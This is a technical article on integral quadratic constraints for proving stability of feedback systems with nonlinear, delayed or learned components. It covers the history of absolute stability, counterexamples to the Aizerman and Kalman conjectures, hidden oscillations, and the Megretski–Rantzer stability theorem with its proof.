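# Integral quadratic constraints: certifying feedback systems that contain nonlinear, delayed, unmodeled or learned components

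## Feedback loops with a component that is not fully known

An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is an inequality that relates a component's input signal to its output signal. Control engineers use IQCs to prove that a feedback system is stable when they have no exact model of one of its parts. That part may be a valve that saturates, a communication delay of uncertain length, a structure whose vibrations nobody has modeled, or a trained neural network. The engineer writes an inequality that the part satisfies, describes the rest of the system with linear equations, and has a computer search for a stability proof that holds for every component satisfying the inequality.

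Feedback means that a system's output affects its input. A cruise control measures a car's speed, compares it with the set speed and adjusts the throttle, which changes the speed. According to history slides from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, feedback can make good systems from bad components and stabilize unstable systems, but the first drawback they list is that it can also cause instability. A correction that is too late or too strong causes a new error, and the errors can grow.

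A system is linear when responses add, so that the response to the sum of two inputs is the sum of the separate responses. It is time-invariant when delaying the input delays the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. The usual way to write such a system is the state-space form

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx + Du,$$

where $u(t)$ is the input, $y(t)$ the output, and the state $x(t)$ a vector of whatever the system carries over from its past, such as positions and speeds. The matrices $A, B, C, D$ are constant. A Laplace transform turns the differential equation into algebra and yields the transfer function

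$$G(s) = C(sI - A)^{-1}B + D .$$

For a sine wave input of frequency $\omega$, the magnitude of $G(j\omega)$ is the amplification and its angle is the phase shift. With zero input, the state decays to zero from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of $A$ have negative real parts. Connecting two linear time-invariant systems of this form in a loop gives another system of the same form, so the same eigenvalue check determines whether the loop is stable. The check does not apply if even one component is nonlinear.

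### The known part and the rest

The standard picture has two boxes joined in a ring. One box, the nominal system $G$, takes in a signal $u$ and puts out a signal $v$. The other, the uncertain block $\Delta$, takes in $v$ and returns $u$. A disturbance enters at each junction:

$$v = Gu + f, \qquad u = \Delta(v) + e .$$

$G$ contains the parts of the system that the engineer knows and can model as linear and time-invariant. Everything else goes into $\Delta$. In *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, the technical report that gave the method its present form, Megretski and Rantzer (1995) call these other components "troublemaking". In *From classical absolute stability tests towards a comprehensive robustness analysis*, Fetzer (2017) gives two reasons for the split. No model matches the real system exactly, so $\Delta$ has to represent the mismatch. Highly accurate models are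 also hard to analyze, so engineers often move a nonlinearity they know fully into $\Delta$ and treat it as only partly known.

An example from Megretski and Rantzer has two such components. A controller multiplies the measured output by $-k$, the measurement arrives after an unknown delay $\theta$, and the actuator saturates: it passes commands between $-1$ and $1$ unchanged and cuts larger ones off at $\pm 1$. Call the process under control, the plant, $G_0(s)$. Then

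$$\Delta(v)(t) = \begin{bmatrix} \mathrm{sat}(v_1(t)) \\ v_2(t-\theta) - v_2(t) \end{bmatrix}, \qquad G(s) = \begin{bmatrix} -k\,G_0(s) & -k \\ G_0(s) & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The second channel of $\Delta$ carries only the difference the delay makes, which is zero when $\theta = 0$. This rewriting does not change the loop's behavior. Other splits would also work; *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (Scholl, 2026) shows that even a single saturation allows more than one split. If $\Delta$ is a memoryless nonlinearity, meaning its output at each moment depends only on its input at that moment, the loop is a Lur'e system.

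### Energy, gain and stability

The energy of a signal $f$ is

$$\|f\|^2 = \int_0^\infty |f(t)|^2\,dt .$$

A pulse that fades out quickly has finite energy, unlike an oscillation that never stops. The gain of a component $F$ is the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound) of $\|F(f)\| / \|f\|$ over all nonzero inputs $f$ of finite energy. For a stable linear time-invariant system with one input and one output, the gain is the peak of $|G(j\omega)|$, the magnitude of the frequency response, over all frequencies $\omega$.

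Nobody can assume that the signals in a loop have finite energy, because that is what a stability proof has to establish. Megretski and Rantzer therefore start from signals with finite energy on every finite time interval. They define the loop as stable if a single constant $c$ exists such that

$$\int_0^T \left(|v|^2 + |u|^2\right)dt \;\le\; c \int_0^T \left(|f|^2 + |e|^2\right)dt$$

for every $T \ge 0$ and every solution. Disturbances of limited energy then produce signals of limited energy. This is input-output stability, and the definition does not mention the state. For a broad class of differential equations, Megretski and Rantzer prove that it amounts to exponential stability: once the disturbances stop, the state shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential.

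Gain alone settles some loops. If the gain of $G$ times the gain of $\Delta$ is below one, a disturbance loses energy on every trip around the loop, and the loop is stable. This is the small-gain theorem, which Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, stated without requiring the components to be linear or time-invariant. Take the plant from the saturation example,

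$$G_0(s) = \frac{s^2}{s^3 + 2s^2 + 2s + 1}, \qquad |G_0(j\omega)|^2 = \frac{\omega^4}{1+\omega^6} .$$

The amplification peaks at about 0.73, when $\omega^6 = 2$. Saturation and delay together have gain 1, since neither can add energy, so the loop is stable for every positive $k$ below about 1.37. This bound is so low because it holds for a delay of any length and for any other component of gain 1 in the same place.

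### Sector bounds and slope restrictions

More knowledge about $\Delta$ gives better figures. A memoryless function $\varphi$ obeys the sector bound $[\alpha, \beta]$ if its graph lies between the lines of slope $\alpha$ and $\beta$ through the origin:

$$(\varphi(v) - \alpha v)(\beta v - \varphi(v)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } v .$$

Saturation and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth S-shaped curve that many neural networks use, both lie in the sector $[0,1]$. A function in a sector may change over time, provided its graph stays between the lines that bound the sector.

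A slope restriction compares two points of the graph with each other:

$$\alpha \le \frac{\varphi(v) - \varphi(v')}{v - v'} \le \beta \quad \text{for all } v \ne v' .$$

Saturation and tanh both satisfy the slope restriction with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. Setting $v' = 0$ shows that a slope-restricted function with $\varphi(0) = 0$ also lies in the sector with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The converse is false. For example, $v \sin^2 v$ lies in the sector $[0,1]$, but it rises and falls more and more steeply as $v$ grows, so it satisfies no finite slope restriction.

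With $u = \varphi(v)$, the sector bound becomes a quadratic inequality in the pair $(v, u)$:

$$-2\alpha\beta\,v^2 + 2(\alpha+\beta)\,vu - 2u^2 \ge 0 .$$

The matrix of this quadratic form has $-2\alpha\beta$ and $-2$ on the diagonal and $\alpha+\beta$ in both other places.

A gain bound $|\varphi(v)| \le \gamma |v|$ has the same form, with the sector $[-\gamma, \gamma]$. Scholl points out that this sector contains $-\varphi$ whenever it contains $\varphi$, so a proof that uses only the gain must also cover an actuator that pushes in the wrong direction. For the saturation example without delay, Megretski and Rantzer instead use the sector $[0,1]$ and apply the circle criterion, a classical test for sector-bounded functions. This increases the certified range from $k < 1.37$ to $k < 8.12$. The undelayed loop is stable for every positive $k$, but proving this requires an inequality that also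 uses the fact that saturation is odd and never decreases.

A bound may also hold only for small signals. For example, tanh stays in the much narrower sector $[0.76, 1]$ while $|v| \le 1$. Proofs in terms of the state can use such a bound to certify a region of initial states. Scholl considers this their main advantage over pure input-output arguments.

### Deleting the unknown component

The central idea is to describe $\Delta$ only by the inequality. The engineer then checks whether all signals that satisfy both the equations of $G$ and the inequality must die out. If they must, the loop is stable with every component that obeys the inequality.

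One way to prove this uses a Lyapunov function: a function $V(x)$ of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every other solution, as energy does in a machine with friction. Suppose $q(v,u) \ge 0$ for every input-output pair of $\Delta$, where $q$ is a quadratic expression. Look for a positive $V$ and a number $\varepsilon > 0$ with

$$\dot V + q(v,u) \le -\varepsilon |x|^2$$

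for all $x$ and all $u$, whether or not $\Delta$ could have produced that $u$. In the real loop, without disturbances, $q$ is nonnegative, so $\dot V \le -\varepsilon|x|^2$ and the state returns to equilibrium. LTH's *Nonlinear Control Theory 2017* (2017) contains a proof of the circle criterion along these lines.

A loop with a single state shows the whole procedure. Let $\dot x = -x + u$ and $v = x$, and assume only that $|\Delta(v)| \le \gamma |v|$, so that $q = \gamma^2 v^2 - u^2$. Try $V = p x^2$ with an unknown number $p > 0$. Then

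$$\dot V + q = 2px(-x+u) + \gamma^2 x^2 - u^2 = \begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{bmatrix} \gamma^2 - 2p & p \\ p & -1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix}.$$

The proof works if this matrix is negative definite, meaning that the expression is negative for every nonzero $(x,u)$. This is equivalent to $p^2 - 2p + \gamma^2 < 0$, which has a solution exactly when $\gamma < 1$, and $p = 1$ then always works. The bound on $\gamma$ cannot be relaxed, because $\gamma = 1$ allows the component $\Delta(v) = v$, which gives $\dot x = 0$, so the state stays at its initial value instead of returning to zero.

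The condition on the matrix is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a requirement that a symmetric matrix whose entries are affine in the unknowns be positive or negative definite. In larger problems, $p$ becomes a symmetric matrix $P$, with $V = x^\top P x$. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimizes a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. In the example, we can find the largest tolerable gain by treating $g = \gamma^2$ as a second unknown and minimizing $-g$, which gives a limit of $g = 1$ at $p = 1$. SDPs are convex, so any locally best solution is also globally best. Checking the answer is easier than finding it, since it only requires substituting $p = 1$ and testing the matrix.

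The same program can use several facts about $\Delta$ at once. If two quadratic inequalities hold, so does any sum of them with nonnegative weights, and the solver finds the weights. IQCs allow still more facts to be used, because an IQC only has to hold after integration over time or frequency, not at every instant.

A certificate obtained this way also covers components that the designer did not consider. If wear changes the shape of a saturation curve but keeps it in the sector, the proof still holds. The proof does not cover a sticking valve that holds a nonzero output at zero input, because the sector bound requires the output to be zero there. The proof also assumes that $G$ is correct, or that $\Delta$ includes its error, and that the loop equations have well-defined solutions. Stability is also a limited guarantee. Fetzer notes that an input-output description alone cannot ensure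 that a physical state, such as a temperature or a bending load, stays below its limit.

If the solver finds no certificate, the loop may still be stable. In that case, Megretski and Rantzer can show that some bounded component satisfies all the chosen inequalities and destabilizes the loop, but that component need not resemble the real one.

### From Lur'e's problem to a general method

In 1944 A. I. Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov asked which linear systems return to rest from every initial state for every nonlinearity in a sector $[0,k]$. This is the problem of absolute stability, on which Liberzon, in *Absolute Stability of Dynamical Systems (Survey)*, estimated that about 1500 publications had appeared by 2002. Two early conjectures, both false, would have reduced the problem to checking linear loops. Around 1960 V.-M. Popov found a sufficient condition that engineers could check on a plot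 because it uses only the frequency response of the linear part. In 1963 Kalman, in *Lyapunov Functions for the Problem of Lur'e in Automatic Control*, related Popov's condition to the existence of a Lyapunov function consisting of a quadratic expression plus an integral of the nonlinearity. V. A. Yakubovich had proved a weaker version of the key lemma a year earlier. He later expressed everything known about the nonlinearity in quadratic forms, and Fetzer describes how this unified the small-gain, circle and (with an added term) Popov tests. *Integral quadratic constraints*, a project page at KTH in Stockholm, dates Yakubovich's notion to the 1960s, while Megretski and Rantzer place its explicit use under that name in the 1970s.

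In the mid-1960s, Zames and I. W. Sandberg instead treated components as maps from input signals to output signals, with no reference to a state. Zames argued that "only coarse information about a system" could be enough to judge its behavior. Jan Willems brought the state back in 1972 with dissipativity. A system is dissipative if it has a storage function, a generalized stored energy, that never grows by more than the energy supplied from outside. For linear systems, searching for such a function leads to an LMI, and Willems recalled in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems* (2007) that LMIs first emerged in the field in this context. Michael Safonov then interpreted stability geometrically, using a functional that separates the input-output pairs of $\Delta$ from those of $G$. By 1995 fast algorithms for LMIs existed, but the theory still put awkward causality restrictions on multipliers, the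 frequency-dependent matrices that define integral quadratic constraints. Megretski and Rantzer proved a stability theorem without those restrictions and added a list of ready-made constraints for common components. The journal version appeared in 1997 under the same title.

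## Loops that pass every linear test and still oscillate

Both of the false conjectures about Lur'e's problem would have replaced the nonlinearity with constant gains. Take a Lur'e system whose nonlinearity $\varphi$ lies in the sector $[\alpha,\beta]$:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu, \qquad v = Cx, \qquad u = \varphi(v).$$

Replacing $\varphi$ with a constant gain $k$ gives the linear loop $\dot x = (A + kBC)x$, and the eigenvalues of $A + kBC$ determine whether it is stable. In 1949 M. A. Aizerman conjectured that if this linear loop is stable for every $k$ from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, then for every $\varphi$ in the sector, the nonlinear loop returns to equilibrium from every initial state.

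According to *Counterexamples to the Kalman Conjectures* (Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2018), Kalman proposed a similar rule in 1957, unaware of Aizerman's work. He assumed more about the nonlinearity, bounding its slope by $\alpha \le \varphi'(v) \le \beta$. This slope restriction implies the sector bound, so any counterexample to Kalman's conjecture also refutes Aizerman's, but not every counterexample to Aizerman's refutes Kalman's.

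### Why the conjectures look right

If either conjecture were true, engineers could settle absolute stability by checking a family of matrices with a single parameter. *The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) also describes an encouraging precedent. In 1877 I. A. Vyshnegradsky derived stability conditions for a steam engine with a Watt governor, leaving out dry friction to make the equations linear. He conjectured that the same conditions ruled out unwanted oscillations in the full model from any starting state. A. A. Andronov and A. G. Maier later proved him right, and Aizerman learned of their result at Andronov's seminar in Moscow.

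The informal argument for stability is also persuasive. Whenever $v \neq 0$, we can write $\varphi(v) = k(t)\,v$, where the gain $k(t) = \varphi(v)/v$ lies in the sector, so at each moment the loop behaves like one of the linear loops that passed the test. Kalman called the conclusion "intuitively clear".

A loop that is stable at every fixed gain can still be unstable when the gain changes. The state of a stable linear loop can grow for a while before it decays, and which states grow depends on the gain. If the gain changes at the right moments, the feedback can put back the energy that the loop loses in each cycle. Similarly, a child can keep a swing going by alternating between standing and crouching in time with the motion, but the swing slows down if the child only stands or only crouches. In a Lur'e system, the oscillation itself determines when the gain changes, because $v$ determines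 $k(t)$.

### A cycle that can be checked by hand

The easiest counterexamples to verify are in discrete time, where signals are sequences of numbers, as in a digital controller. A linear loop of this kind is stable when all its eigenvalues have magnitude below one. Heath, Carrasco and de la Sen (2015), in *Second-order counterexamples to the discrete-time Kalman conjecture*, give an example whose output obeys

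$$y_{i+1} = 1.8\,y_i - 0.81\,y_{i-1} - \varphi(y_i).$$

For a linear gain, $\varphi(y) = ky$, the eigenvalues are the roots of $z^2 - (1.8-k)z + 0.81$. The loop is stable for every $k$ from 0 up to 3.61.

Now let $\varphi(y) = 2.1\,\mathrm{sat}(y)$. Its slope is 2.1 between $-1$ and $1$ and zero elsewhere, well inside the permitted range, so both conjectures predict that $y$ goes to zero. Start instead from $y_0 = 1.2756$ and $y_1 = 1.0320$. Both values exceed 1, so the saturation puts out its limit:

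$$\begin{aligned} y_2 &= 1.8(1.0320) - 0.81(1.2756) - 2.1 = -1.2756,\\ y_3 &= 1.8(-1.2756) - 0.81(1.0320) + 2.1 = -1.0320. \end{aligned}$$

These are the starting values with their signs reversed. Two more steps reverse the signs again, and the output repeats every four steps forever.

The effective gain $\varphi(y)/y$ alternates between $2.1/1.2756 \approx 1.65$ and $2.1/1.0320 \approx 2.03$. With either gain held constant, both eigenvalues have magnitude 0.9 and every oscillation dies out. When the gains alternate, however, the matrix that advances the state by two steps has an eigenvalue of exactly $-1$, so the corresponding motion changes sign every two steps without decaying.

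This cycle also attracts nearby trajectories. As long as $|y|$ stays above 1, the saturation output does not react to small changes in $y$. A small deviation $d$ then obeys $d_{i+1} = 1.8d_i - 0.81d_{i-1}$, whose solutions decay to zero. (Saturation has corners, whereas Kalman assumed a derivative, but Heath and colleagues point to a construction that turns such an example into a smooth one.)

This nonlinearity produces the four-step cycle only if the slope exceeds about 2.03. Other nonlinearities produce cycles at lower slopes. Wang, Carrasco and Heath (2017), in *Phase limitations of Zames-Falb multipliers*, combined saturation with a dead zone, a range of inputs that produce no output, and found a cycle at slope 1.3666. They also used a multiplier test to prove the loop stable up to slope 1.3028. The true limit lies between these values, so the linear test overestimates it by a factor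 of more than 2.6. Seiler and Carrasco (2020), in *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture*, gave a systematic way to build destabilizing nonlinearities for plants that meet a phase condition.

Symmetry can matter as much as slope. Another example from Heath and colleagues has two states, $p$ and $q$:

$$p_{i+1} = 0.5p_i + 1.6q_i, \qquad q_{i+1} = \varphi(-1.2p_i - 2q_i).$$

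Here $\varphi$ has slope 1 between its limits, and the linear loop is stable for gains up to $25/23 \approx 1.09$. The nonlinear loop is also stable when the limits are $-1$ and $1$, but when they are $-2$ and $1$ it has a stable three-step cycle in which $\varphi$ outputs 0.877, $-2$ and 1 in turn. The asymmetric case matters even for actuators with symmetric limits, because a constant disturbance or a nonzero set point moves the resting point closer to one limit than to the other. A proof that relies on symmetry then no longer applies.

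### Counterexamples in continuous time

Aizerman's conjecture holds for second-order continuous-time systems except, according to Kuznetsov and colleagues, in special cases where solutions escape to infinity. N. N. Krasovsky found such a case in 1952. In the same year, he and E. A. Barbashin published a global stability theorem that requires the Lyapunov function to grow without limit in every direction, to address this kind of escape. Without this condition, the function's value can keep falling while the state goes to infinity.

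Among systems that pass the linear test, sustained oscillations first appear at third order. In the 1950s V. A. Pliss developed an analytical method for finding periodic solutions in these third-order systems, and his 1958 work refuted Aizerman's conjecture for them. In *On problems of Aizerman and Kalman*, Leonov, Kuznetsov and Bragin (2010) recognized that a generalized form of this method is a special case of the describing function method, which approximates an oscillation by a sine wave. They combined it with numerical computation to construct new classes of counterexamples.

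Kalman's conjecture holds in continuous time up to third order and fails in general from fourth order on. R. E. Fitts found the first counterexamples in 1966 through experiments with fourth-order systems. N. E. Barabanov worked on the problem in 1988, and a system named after him is now another standard case. Kuznetsov and colleagues built on Fitts's system to produce examples with smooth nonlinearities, some of which oscillate periodically and others chaotically. In discrete time, the conjecture holds only for first-order systems.

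Wang and colleagues give a fourth-order example that is easy to write down:

$$G(s) = \frac{s^2}{(s^2 + 0.5s + 1)^2}.$$

This plant is stable in negative feedback with every positive linear gain. The nonlinearity is a one-sided saturation whose output is zero for positive inputs $v$, $1000v$ for $v$ between $-1$ and $0$, and $-1000$ below that. In the paper's simulation, a constant input of 100 drives the loop for 20 seconds and then stops, but the signals do not appear to settle afterwards. They did settle in the paper's simulations with symmetric saturation. The plant advances slow sine waves by almost 180 degrees and delays fast ones by almost as much, which plants of order three or less cannot do.

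The evidence here is weaker than for the discrete-time cycles. The four-step cycle above can be checked using only exact arithmetic with fractions, but a differential equation solver makes small errors at every step, and Wang and colleagues warn that numerical reliability can be a problem for counterexamples of this kind.

### Hidden oscillations

An oscillation is self-excited if it can start from states near an unstable equilibrium. It is hidden if no trajectory that starts close enough to an equilibrium reaches the oscillation. The oscillations in these counterexamples coexist with a stable equilibrium, so they are hidden.

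The usual simulation starts near the equilibrium, adds a small disturbance and watches the response. In the four-step example, starting from two values of 0.5 keeps $|y|$ below 1, where the loop is linear with gain 2.1, and the output decays. More runs like this would show the same result. *Hidden Attractor in Chua's Circuits* explains that no numerical procedure can follow a trajectory from the equilibrium to a hidden oscillation, because states near the equilibrium do not lead to it. Sampling more widely helps only if some samples land in the region that does, and nobody knows beforehand where that region is or how large. In a system with many state variables, it is easy to miss.

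Harmonic balance, the standard engineering shortcut for predicting oscillations, can also miss them. It assumes that the oscillation is nearly a sine wave and ignores the other frequencies that the nonlinearity creates. For a sine wave centered on zero, an odd memoryless function then reduces to an average gain that lies in the sector. If the loop is stable for every constant gain in the sector, harmonic balance predicts no oscillation.

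*Algorithms for finding hidden oscillations in nonlinear systems* (Bragin, Vagaitsev and colleagues, 2011) uses a modified form of harmonic balance only to find a starting oscillation in a related system that is easier to analyze. It then gradually changes that system into the one of interest and follows the oscillation numerically. This method can prove a loop unsafe, but the loop may still be unsafe if the search finds no oscillation.

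A model of flutter, the self-sustaining vibration of an aircraft surface, shows how a hidden oscillation can arise physically. M. V. Keldysh studied a damper with dry friction in the 1940s. With one degree of freedom, the angle $\theta$ obeys

$$J\ddot\theta + \mu\dot\theta + (\Phi + \kappa\dot\theta^2)\,\mathrm{sign}(\dot\theta) + k\theta = 0,$$

where $J$ is the moment of inertia, $k$ the stiffness, $\Phi$ the dry friction, $\kappa$ a damper constant and $\mu$ the net linear damping, which can be negative. Dry friction stops small motions. At medium speeds, a sufficiently negative $\mu$ can feed in more energy than friction removes. At high speeds, the term with $\kappa$ wins again. The system can therefore come to rest after a small push and oscillate indefinitely after a larger one. This model is not a counterexample to Kalman's conjecture, because its friction term jumps at zero speed,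 but Kuznetsov and colleagues report that a four-dimensional version of Keldysh's model does yield counterexamples.

Keldysh used harmonic balance, an approximate method, to predict two periodic motions whenever $\mu < -2.08\sqrt{\Phi\kappa}$. In numerical tests at $\mu = -2.9\sqrt{\Phi\kappa}$, Kuznetsov and colleagues found both motions, and the outer one was a hidden oscillation that attracted nearby trajectories. At $\mu = -2.095\sqrt{\Phi\kappa}$, just inside the range where Keldysh predicted two periodic motions, they found neither, and the computed trajectories came to rest. A Lyapunov function proves that every motion comes to rest if $\mu > -2\sqrt{\Phi\kappa}$.

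### Positive systems

Checking linear gains is enough for positive systems, whose state and output stay nonnegative whenever the initial state and inputs are nonnegative, as in models of concentrations or populations. A system is positive exactly when $B$ and $C$ have no negative entries and $A$ is a Metzler matrix, meaning that its off-diagonal entries are nonnegative.

Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, state an Aizerman-type theorem for such systems that covers several inputs and outputs and nonlinearities that change over time. Suppose that $B$ and $C$ are nonnegative and that

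$$\Sigma_1 y \le \Phi(y,t) \le \Sigma_2 y \quad \text{for all } y \ge 0,$$

where $\Phi$ now stands for the nonlinearity, $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are constant matrices, and the inequalities hold entry by entry. If $A + B\Sigma_1 C$ is Metzler and all eigenvalues of $A + B\Sigma_2 C$ have negative real parts, the state decays exponentially from every nonnegative starting point.

Two quantities that feed each other show why this works:

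$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + \varphi(x_2), \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad 0 \le \varphi(x_2) \le \beta x_2 .$$

The linear loop with gain $\beta$ is stable exactly when $\beta < 1$. In that case, choose a number $c$ between $\beta$ and 1 and take the weighted sum $V = x_1 + c\,x_2$ as the Lyapunov function. Then

$$\dot V = -(1-c)x_1 - c\,x_2 + \varphi(x_2) \le -(1-c)x_1 - (c-\beta)x_2 ,$$

which is negative for every nonzero, nonnegative state. The nonlinearity can switch between gains as it likes, because a smaller gain only makes $V$ fall faster. No timing can do more harm than the largest gain held constant.

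One linear check therefore covers the whole sector. *A linear dissipativity approach to incremental input-to-state stability* (2024) proves that a positive system is stable at every gain between zero and the largest exactly when it is stable at the largest. If the system is stable without feedback, the check needs only its response to constant inputs. With one input and one output, the condition is $\beta\,G(0) < 1$, where $G(0)$ is the steady output for a constant input of 1. *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited* (2022) adds that if the slope of $\varphi$ stays between 0 and $\beta$, any two trajectories approach each other exponentially. It finds that Aizerman's conjecture also holds when $A$ is symmetric and $B$ is parallel to $C^\top$.

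Many control loops fall outside these classes because a controller usually acts against the error, and this negative feedback often puts negative entries off the diagonal of the loop matrix. Holding the gain constant at its largest value may then not be the worst case.

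## The stability theorem and its proof

The theorem of Megretski and Rantzer combines an inequality that holds for every input-output pair of $\Delta$ with a condition on $G$ at each frequency. By contrast, a test with constant gains covers only a small part of the possible behavior of $\Delta$.

Let $\hat v(j\omega)$ be the Fourier transform of a signal $v$, which describes the signal as a mixture of sine waves. Scale the transform so that it preserves energy. A multiplier $\Pi$ assigns to each frequency a matrix $\Pi(j\omega)$ that equals its own conjugate transpose and whose entries stay bounded. It defines the quadratic form

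$$\sigma(v,u) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \begin{bmatrix} \hat v(j\omega) \\ \hat u(j\omega) \end{bmatrix}^{*} \Pi(j\omega) \begin{bmatrix} \hat v(j\omega) \\ \hat u(j\omega) \end{bmatrix} d\omega ,$$

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The component $\Delta$ satisfies the IQC defined by $\Pi$ if $\sigma(v,\Delta(v)) \ge 0$ for every input $v$ of finite energy.

If $\Pi$ is constant, $\sigma$ equals the same quadratic expression integrated over time. Every sector bound is therefore an IQC, with the sector's matrix as $\Pi$. A multiplier that varies with frequency can express constraints that a constant one cannot. Megretski and Rantzer describe such a constraint as a virtual experiment in which $v$ and $u$ pass through a stable linear filter with two outputs, and the energy of each output is measured. The constraint requires that the energy of one output is never smaller than that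 of the other.

### The three conditions

Assume that $G$ is linear, time-invariant and stable, and that $\Delta$ has finite gain and is causal, meaning that its output up to any time depends only on its input up to that time. The loop is well-posed if $v - G\Delta(v) = r$ has exactly one solution $v$ for every $r$, and $v$ depends causally on $r$. The theorem replaces $\Delta$ with $\tau\Delta$, where $\tau$ is a number that turns the feedback up from zero to full strength. The loop is stable if some multiplier $\Pi$ meets three conditions:

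1. The loop with $\tau\Delta$ in place of $\Delta$ is well-posed for every $\tau \in [0,1]$.
2. The component $\tau\Delta$ satisfies the IQC defined by $\Pi$ for every $\tau \in [0,1]$.
3. There is an $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, at every frequency $\omega$,

$$G^*\Pi_{11}G + G^*\Pi_{12} + \Pi_{12}^*G + \Pi_{22} \le -\varepsilon I .$$

Here $G$ stands for $G(j\omega)$, $\Pi_{11}$ and $\Pi_{22}$ are the diagonal blocks of $\Pi(j\omega)$, and $\Pi_{12}$ is its upper right block.

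Condition 3 implies $\sigma(Gu,u) \le -\varepsilon\|u\|^2$ for every $u$ of finite energy. In a loop without disturbances, $v = Gu$ and $u = \Delta(v)$, so $\sigma(v,u)$ must be both nonnegative and at most $-\varepsilon\|u\|^2$. This is possible only if $u = 0$, so the loop has no nonzero signals of finite energy.

This does not yet prove stability, because a signal that grows forever has infinite energy and $\sigma$ is not defined for it. In a second report, from 1997, Megretski and Rantzer give an example with

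$$G(s) = \frac{2}{s+1}, \qquad \Delta(v) = v, \qquad \sigma(v,u) = 0.2\|v\|^2 - \|v-u\|^2 .$$

For $\Delta$, this gives $\sigma = 0.2\|v\|^2 \ge 0$. For $G$, the expression in condition 3 is $0.8/(1+\omega^2) - 1 \le -0.2$. Both inequalities hold, but the loop equation is $\dot x = -x + 2x = x$, whose nonzero solutions grow exponentially.

With $\tau\Delta$ in place of $\Delta$, the loop equation becomes $\dot x = (2\tau - 1)x$, which loses stability at $\tau = 0.5$. The constraint becomes $0.2 - (1-\tau)^2 \ge 0$, which fails for every $\tau$ below about 0.55. This violates condition 2, so the theorem does not apply.

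Checking condition 2 for every $\tau$ often takes no extra work. If the block $\Pi_{11}$, which acts on $v$, is positive semidefinite and the block $\Pi_{22}$, which acts on $u$, is negative semidefinite, it is enough to check $\Delta$ itself. This is because $\sigma(v,\tau\Delta(v))$ is then a concave function of $\tau$ that is nonnegative at $\tau = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, so it is nonnegative in between. This argument does not apply to the example, where $\Pi_{11} = -0.8$ is negative.

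### The proof in three steps

Let $r = v - \tau G\Delta(v)$. The loop equations give $r = f + Ge$, so $r$ combines the two disturbances, and the proof has to bound $v$ in terms of $r$.

**Step 1: one bound for all $\tau$.** Take any $v$ of finite energy and let $u = \tau\Delta(v)$, so that $v = Gu + r$. Let $m_{11}$ and $m_{12}$ be the largest norms of the blocks $\Pi_{11}$ and $\Pi_{12}$ over all frequencies, and let $M = m_{11}\|G\| + m_{12}$. Expanding the quadratic form around the pair $(Gu,u)$ gives

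$$0 \le \sigma(Gu + r, u) \le -\varepsilon\|u\|^2 + 2M\|r\|\,\|u\| + m_{11}\|r\|^2 .$$

The first inequality is condition 2, and the term $-\varepsilon\|u\|^2$ comes from condition 3. The middle term is at most $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|u\|^2 + \tfrac{2M^2}{\varepsilon}\|r\|^2$. It follows that

$$\|u\| \le \kappa\|r\|, \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{\frac{2m_{11}}{\varepsilon} + \frac{4M^2}{\varepsilon^2}},$$

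and since $\|v\| \le \|G\|\,\|u\| + \|r\|$,

$$\|v\| \le c_0 \|v - \tau G\Delta(v)\|, \qquad c_0 = 1 + \kappa\|G\| .$$

The constant $c_0$ does not depend on $\tau$. The bound still covers only signals already known to have finite energy.

**Step 2: a small extension.** Suppose the loop is stable at some $\tau$, and let $\|v\|_T$ denote the norm of $v$ over the interval from 0 to $T$. If we set $r$ to zero after time $T$, the shortened disturbance has finite energy, so the stable loop responds with a finite-energy signal, and step 1 applies to it. This response equals $v$ up to time $T$ because the loop is causal. Hence $\|v\|_T \le c_0\|v - \tau G\Delta(v)\|_T$ for every $T$, even if $v$ has infinite energy.

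Now increase $\tau$ to $\nu$. Since $v - \tau G\Delta(v) = v - \nu G\Delta(v) + (\nu-\tau)G\Delta(v)$,

$$\|v\|_T \le c_0\|v - \nu G\Delta(v)\|_T + c_0(\nu-\tau)\|G\|\,\|\Delta\|\,\|v\|_T .$$

If $\nu - \tau < 1/(c_0\|G\|\,\|\Delta\|)$, the coefficient of the last term is less than one. We can then move that term to the left side and bound $\|v\|_T$ by a multiple of the disturbance, so the loop is also stable at $\nu$.

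**Step 3: induction.** At $\tau = 0$ there is no feedback and $v = r$, so the loop is stable. Applying step 2 repeatedly extends stability to larger values of $\tau$. Because step 1 gives the same $c_0$ for every $\tau$, the permitted increase never shrinks, and finitely many increases reach $\tau = 1$. For example, if $G$ has gain 1 and $\Delta$ has gain 0.9, the triangle inequality gives $c_0 = 10$. Each increase can then be anything below $1/9$, so ten increases of 0.1 reach $\tau = 1$.

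Mathematicians call such a continuous deformation from one object to another a homotopy.

### Loops without a unique solution or a margin

Step 2 assumes that the loop has a solution at $\nu$ and that the solution does not depend on future disturbances. Condition 1 guarantees this. The condition can fail when $G$ has a feedthrough term, a nonzero $D$, because $v(t)$ then depends on itself at the same instant. The function $\varphi(v) = v\sin^2 v$ has gain 1. Put it in a loop with the constant $G = 0.5$:

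$$v = 0.5\,v\sin^2 v + f .$$

The loop gain is only 0.5, and every solution obeys $|v| \le 2|f|$. But at $f = 3$ there are three solutions, near 3.02, 3.88 and 5.13, and the equation does not determine which one occurs. Without feedthrough, the loop is an ordinary differential equation, to which standard existence theorems apply. *Well-posedness of Lur’e systems with feedthrough* (2025) gives simple examples in which assumptions that guarantee well-posedness without feedthrough are not enough with it, and gives conditions that restore well-posedness.

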